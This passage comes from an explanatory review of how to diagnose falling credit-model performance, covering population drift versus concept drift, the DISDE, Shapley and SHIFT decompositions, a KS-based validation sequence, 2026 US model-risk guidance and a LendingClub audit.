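The comparison depends most on loans that the classifier cannot confidently assign to one period. If it can confidently assign nearly every loan, the periods have almost no common support and the comparison fails. Economic inputs are therefore difficult to use. If national unemployment was below 5% throughout the first period and above 9% throughout the second, a classifier with the unemployment rate as an input will assign every loan correctly. The analyst then has to leave unemployment out, and its effect on default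 will appear as concept drift.

### Tests on employment data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census records from 2018, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each problem deliberately, so they knew what the method should find. In the first experiment, they trained the model on West Virginia records without education data and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. In the other two, they trained it on data with only young people or too many of them, and applied it to the general population.

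| Training data | First term (points) | Concept drift (points) | Third term (points) | Accuracy on new population | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education data | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 61% | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 69% | 80% |

The repairs were, in order, adding education to the model, collecting data on all ages, and reweighting the existing data.

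The West Virginia result is the most relevant to mortgages. The two states' populations differ in education, but the model had no record of education, so most of the fall in accuracy appeared as concept drift (6.29 points, with a standard error of about 1). Cai and colleagues knew which variable was missing because they had removed it, but a lender that finds a large concept drift term has to guess, and may never have collected the variable.

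The other two experiments correctly show almost no concept drift, but they are less useful for choosing a repair. In the third experiment, the third term is more than twice the first. Under the suggested reading, this means new data is needed, yet reweighting the old data worked well. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the two population terms may not mean much.

A further experiment, on satellite images, shows how much the split depends on the characteristics used. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. For each network, they split the fall in performance using the features that network had learned to extract from the images.

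| Training method | Population drift, both terms (points) | Concept drift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Designed to make the two periods' features look alike | 1.7 | 5.3 |

The second method removed most of the population drift, but the total fall in performance was nearly as large as before. With this method, the same features were associated with different kinds of land use in the two periods. A lender could get a similar result by replacing detailed borrower data with broad categories whose shares happen to stay stable.

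DISDE compares only two periods at a time and works only for error measures that are averages over individual borrowers. It therefore does not apply directly to the AUC or the KS statistic, which depend on how defaulters' scores compare with other borrowers' scores.

### Finding the variables responsible

Feng and colleagues first split the fall in a model's performance into population drift and concept drift, then divide each part among individual variables. The second step shows a lender which characteristics are involved, which the overall split cannot show.

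For each set of variables, Feng and colleagues propose a form for a shift in those variables alone and measure how well it reproduces the performance changes seen across different kinds of people. They then use the Shapley value to average each variable's contribution over all possible sets. Their method doesn't need a complete diagram of which variables cause which or strict assumptions about the mathematical form of the relations, while older methods of this kind need one or the other.

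Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people in Nebraska had public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having public insurance in the two states. Annual income contributed far more to this change than any other variable they compared. They suggest that the cost of living may be the reason, since the same income buys more in one state than in the other.

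A mortgage lender could use such a result to decide what to investigate. If most of the concept drift involved the loan-to-value ratio, falling house prices would be an obvious possible cause. Drift concentrated among borrowers without proof of income would suggest fraud or weaker screening. But the method can assign drift only to variables in the data. If lenders stop asking about job security, the method will assign any resulting change to recorded characteristics that are related to job security.

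### Finding the people affected

Average performance can also hide a serious failure in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a method called SHIFT that looks for such groups. The analyst first decides how large a group must be, and how large a fall in performance, to be worth investigating. SHIFT then works in two stages:

1. Test whether population drift has caused an unacceptable fall in any sufficiently large group, and do the same for concept drift. One part of the data suggests a candidate group and the rest tests it, so that the same chance pattern cannot both suggest the group and confirm it.
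2. If a test finds such a group, check whether a shift in a single variable, or a few, is enough to explain the fall.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a hospital serving mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

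The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of drift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After correcting the number, they no longer found a significant fall in performance in any group when they tested for population drift.

Mortgage data have similar problems. For example, some loan records omit second mortgages. If the share of incomplete records changes between two periods, the change in record-keeping can look like a change in borrowers or in risk.

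The second stage of SHIFT gives weaker evidence than the first because it flags a variable when the test *fails* to reject it as a sufficient explanation. With little data, the test rejects few explanations, so a flag means only that the analyst cannot yet rule the variable out.

Singh and colleagues also tested SHIFT on insurance data from Nebraska and Louisiana. It flagged demographic variables as a sufficient explanation for both kinds of drift, whereas Feng and colleagues had identified income. The two studies used different samples and grouped the variables differently. Feng and colleagues had also treated age, sex and race as background variables, which their method does not rank. A variable may therefore be missing from the top of a ranking because of how the analyst set up the comparison.

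### A sequence for credit model validators

Banks employ validators to check models independently of the people who built them. Wang, who works as one, proposes a fixed sequence of tests for finding out why a credit model's ranking power has fallen. It uses the KS statistic, which in symbols is

KS = maxₜ |F₁(t) − F₀(t)|

F₁(t) is the share of defaulters with a score of t or less, and F₀(t) is the same share among borrowers who repaid. If 70% of defaulters but only 20% of the others score below 600, the gap at 600 is 50 points. The KS statistic is the largest such gap at any score. The sequence has four steps:

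1. Check that the fall is too large to be chance.
2. Remove the effect of changes in the mix of products.
3. Remove the effect of changes in other recorded characteristics.
4. Treat whatever remains as deterioration of the model.

The analyst moves to the next step only if the remaining fall is above a limit the bank has set. In the simulations, Wang uses a limit of 20% of the original KS.

Step 1 uses the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. The analyst draws defaulters and non-defaulters at random with replacement from the existing data, recalculates the percentage change in the KS, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Wang counts a breach as confirmed only if the entire interval is below −20%. In one simulation the KS fell by 20.5%, but the interval extended above −20%, so the recommended response was to monitor the model more often.

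This rule prevents false alarms but can miss real problems in small portfolios. With 100 defaults in each period, a KS of 37% has a standard error of about 5 points. A fall by a third, to about 25%, would not be statistically significant, and the sequence would stop at the first step.

### Correcting for products and borrowers

In step 2, Wang sets aside products that exist in only one period, then reweights the earlier loans so that each remaining product has its current share. If a product's share grew from 30% to 70%, each of its earlier loans gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

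Wang tested this step on artificial data:

| What changed in the simulation | KS before | KS after | Change left after correction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two products exchanged shares of 70% and 30% | 59.8% | 45.8% | −1.5% | Stop |
| One product left and another entered | 68.9% | 55.0% | −1.4% | Stop |

In a third simulation, the product shares stayed the same but the model separated borrowers less well within each product. A fall of 47.2% remained after the correction, so the analysis went on to step 3.

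Step 3 uses a classifier to tell the periods apart, as DISDE does, but Wang gives each early loan the weight q(x)/p(x), which makes the early mix match the later one completely. In the invented example, the weights are 0.75 for type A and 2 for type B. These weights have no upper limit. If a type of borrower grew from 0.1% of loans to 10%, each early loan of that type would count 100 times, and a few unusual borrowers could determine the result. DISDE's weights for early loans are proportional to q/(p + q), so they cannot become extreme in this way.

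Two simulations test the third step. In the first, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the earlier data gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the entire fall. In the second, the distribution of borrower characteristics stayed the same, but the model separated borrowers less well. The KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the change in borrowers explained none of the fall.

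In the second simulation, the classifier should have done no better than guessing, with an AUC near 0.5, if the characteristics had the same distribution in both periods. Wang reports an AUC of 0.644 and describes it as close to uninformative. The classifier may have memorized some of its training data, which would be a problem in practice because its probabilities determine the weights.

The simulations show that the arithmetic works when the analyst has recorded everything that matters. Wang does not test the sequence on real loans.

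### Population change in the remainder

Wang treats a large remainder as evidence that the model no longer works adequately. Wang lists three possible causes: a changed relation between borrower characteristics and default, a weaker ranking of borrowers, and a model form that no longer suits the conditions. An unrecorded change in who borrows can produce the same remainder.

Suppose the invented lender keeps making 80% of its loans to type A and 20% to type B. In both periods, type A borrowers with insecure work default at 11.5% and other type A borrowers at 1.5%. The share of type A borrowers with insecure work rises from 5% to 25%, so type A's default rate rises from 2% to 4%. Type B's default rate stays at 10%.

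The KS falls from 36.9% to 19.5%, a relative drop of 47%. The recorded mix has not changed, so steps 2 and 3 account for none of the drop, and the sequence attributes all of it to the model. If the lender had recorded job security, reweighting would have accounted for the whole drop.

The model needs attention in either case, because it now ranks borrowers poorly. But recalibration, one of the remedies Wang lists for the last step, would not restore the ranking. The lender would have to start recording job security, or find out why it is attracting different people. The cause might be an advertising campaign that the people who validate the model may not know about.

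### How the order assigns responsibility

The KS for the original invented lender hardly changed, from 36.9% in the first period to 36.8% in the second, although the model predicted fewer than half of the later defaults. Wang's sequence would never have started, because it starts only when a model loses ranking power.

The near-constant KS hides two changes that offset each other, and their size depends on the order.

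| Order | Effect of the new mix (points) | Effect of the new default rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | +2.1 | −2.2 |
| Change the default rates first | +4.2 | −4.3 |

In the second order, the new default rates lower the KS by 4.3 points, and the new mix then raises it by 4.2. Wang changes the mix first, which would attribute a loss of 2.2 points to the model. Changing the default rates first would attribute almost twice as much.

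The order of steps 2 and 3 also matters. Suppose a bank starts selling more loans through brokers, whose customers have weaker finances. If the bank counts broker loans as a separate product, step 2 will attribute the whole effect of this change to the product mix, including the part that comes from weaker borrowers. If the bank does not record the sales channel, step 3 will attribute the effect to borrower characteristics, to the extent that the bank has recorded them.

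New products are the most serious case. Wang sets them aside because there are no earlier results to compare them with, and recommends monitoring them separately. But a model may fail because a new product differs from the products it was built on. A bank that stopped after step 2 could conclude its model was sound without testing it on the loans most likely to cause losses. Before the crash, subprime lenders were quickly adding risky loan types.

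A fixed order still has a practical advantage because it stops validators from choosing the order after they see the results, which could let them choose whom to blame. Reporting both orders would also prevent this and would show how much the answer depends on the order.

### What US supervisors now expect

Wang designed the sequence to meet SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version of the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring that Wang cites.

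Under the new text, banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it does not, they may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. These changes can cause both population drift and concept drift, but the Federal Reserve does not ask banks to separate the two. It also sets no numerical limit, such as 20%, and leaves each bank to choose its own methods and limits.

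The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Wang's sequence is therefore one way to follow good practice, but no US supervisor requires it.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC (2026) covers in a later framework for its examiners. In that framework, the OCC confirms that the April principles apply to other models, including conventional credit scoring models.

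### What the evidence can support

The outcome in a credit file is only a proxy for what a lender wants to know. Whether a loan appears as defaulted depends on the borrower, how long the lender waited, and which loans stayed in the data. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* proposes checks for such data. The paper fixes the limits and the rules for interpreting the results in advance, so that they could not be adjusted to fit a preferred explanation.

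They trained three kinds of model on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, and tested them on loans from 2016. The recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The protocol makes five checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the old models still rank borrowers? | Yes, with AUCs slightly higher than on 2013 loans |
| Would models trained on 2016 loans rank them much better? | No, the AUC gain averaged 0.013 |
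| Are the predicted default rates right? | No, but one uniform adjustment removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error |
| Has each characteristic's own link with default changed? | Somewhat, by about 2.5 times the normal random variation for numeric characteristics |
| Could the checks have found a change in the relation? | Only a large one, and clearly only with one of the three kinds of model |

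The last check altered some of the 2016 outcomes to create a known change in how credit scores and debt-to-income ratios relate to default. The checks responded clearly only at the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for random forests. The other results therefore cannot rule out smaller changes.

If an accurate model needs the same upward adjustment for everyone, borrowers with the same recorded characteristics are defaulting more often, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. The protocol's wording can therefore mislead, because its rules classify the main problem as a shift in the overall default rate, with no strong evidence that the relation between characteristics and default has changed. The calibration error before adjustment was 7 to 8 points, about as large as the rise in the default rate, so the recorded mix of borrowers probably explains little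 of that rise.

The cause could still lie in the data. The LendingClub file contains only loans that had ended, and it gives neither their length nor the date when the outcomes were collected. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans, of which 150 will eventually default. Halfway through, 90 have defaulted, 300 have been repaid early, and 610 are still being paid. A file of only the finished loans would show a default rate of 90 / 390 = 23%, although the final rate will be 15%. An analyst comparing these loans with an older, completed vintage would see a large increase in risk even if the risk had not changed.

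The researchers could not tell how much of the LendingClub increase came from this effect rather than from real changes in borrowers or risk. A more elaborate decomposition would not help, because the file lacks the necessary dates. A lender with full records can avoid the problem by comparing vintages at the same age and keeping unfinished loans in the data.

### Acting without a diagnosis

A lender may not need to identify the cause of a fall in performance before responding. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) makes no assumption about which kind of drift occurred. Its rule leaves the model unchanged while the inputs are stable, recalibrates it if the inputs have changed moderately and its predictions are poorly calibrated, and retrains it if the inputs have changed a lot.

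They tested versions of this rule on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Their preferred version cut costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and ranked borrowers only slightly less well. The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. They also chose the limits using the amount of drift observed over the same years, which no lender could have known at the start.

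The rule shares the main weakness of the population stability index because it does nothing until the inputs change. It would not detect a fall in house prices that left the recorded characteristics of new borrowers unchanged.
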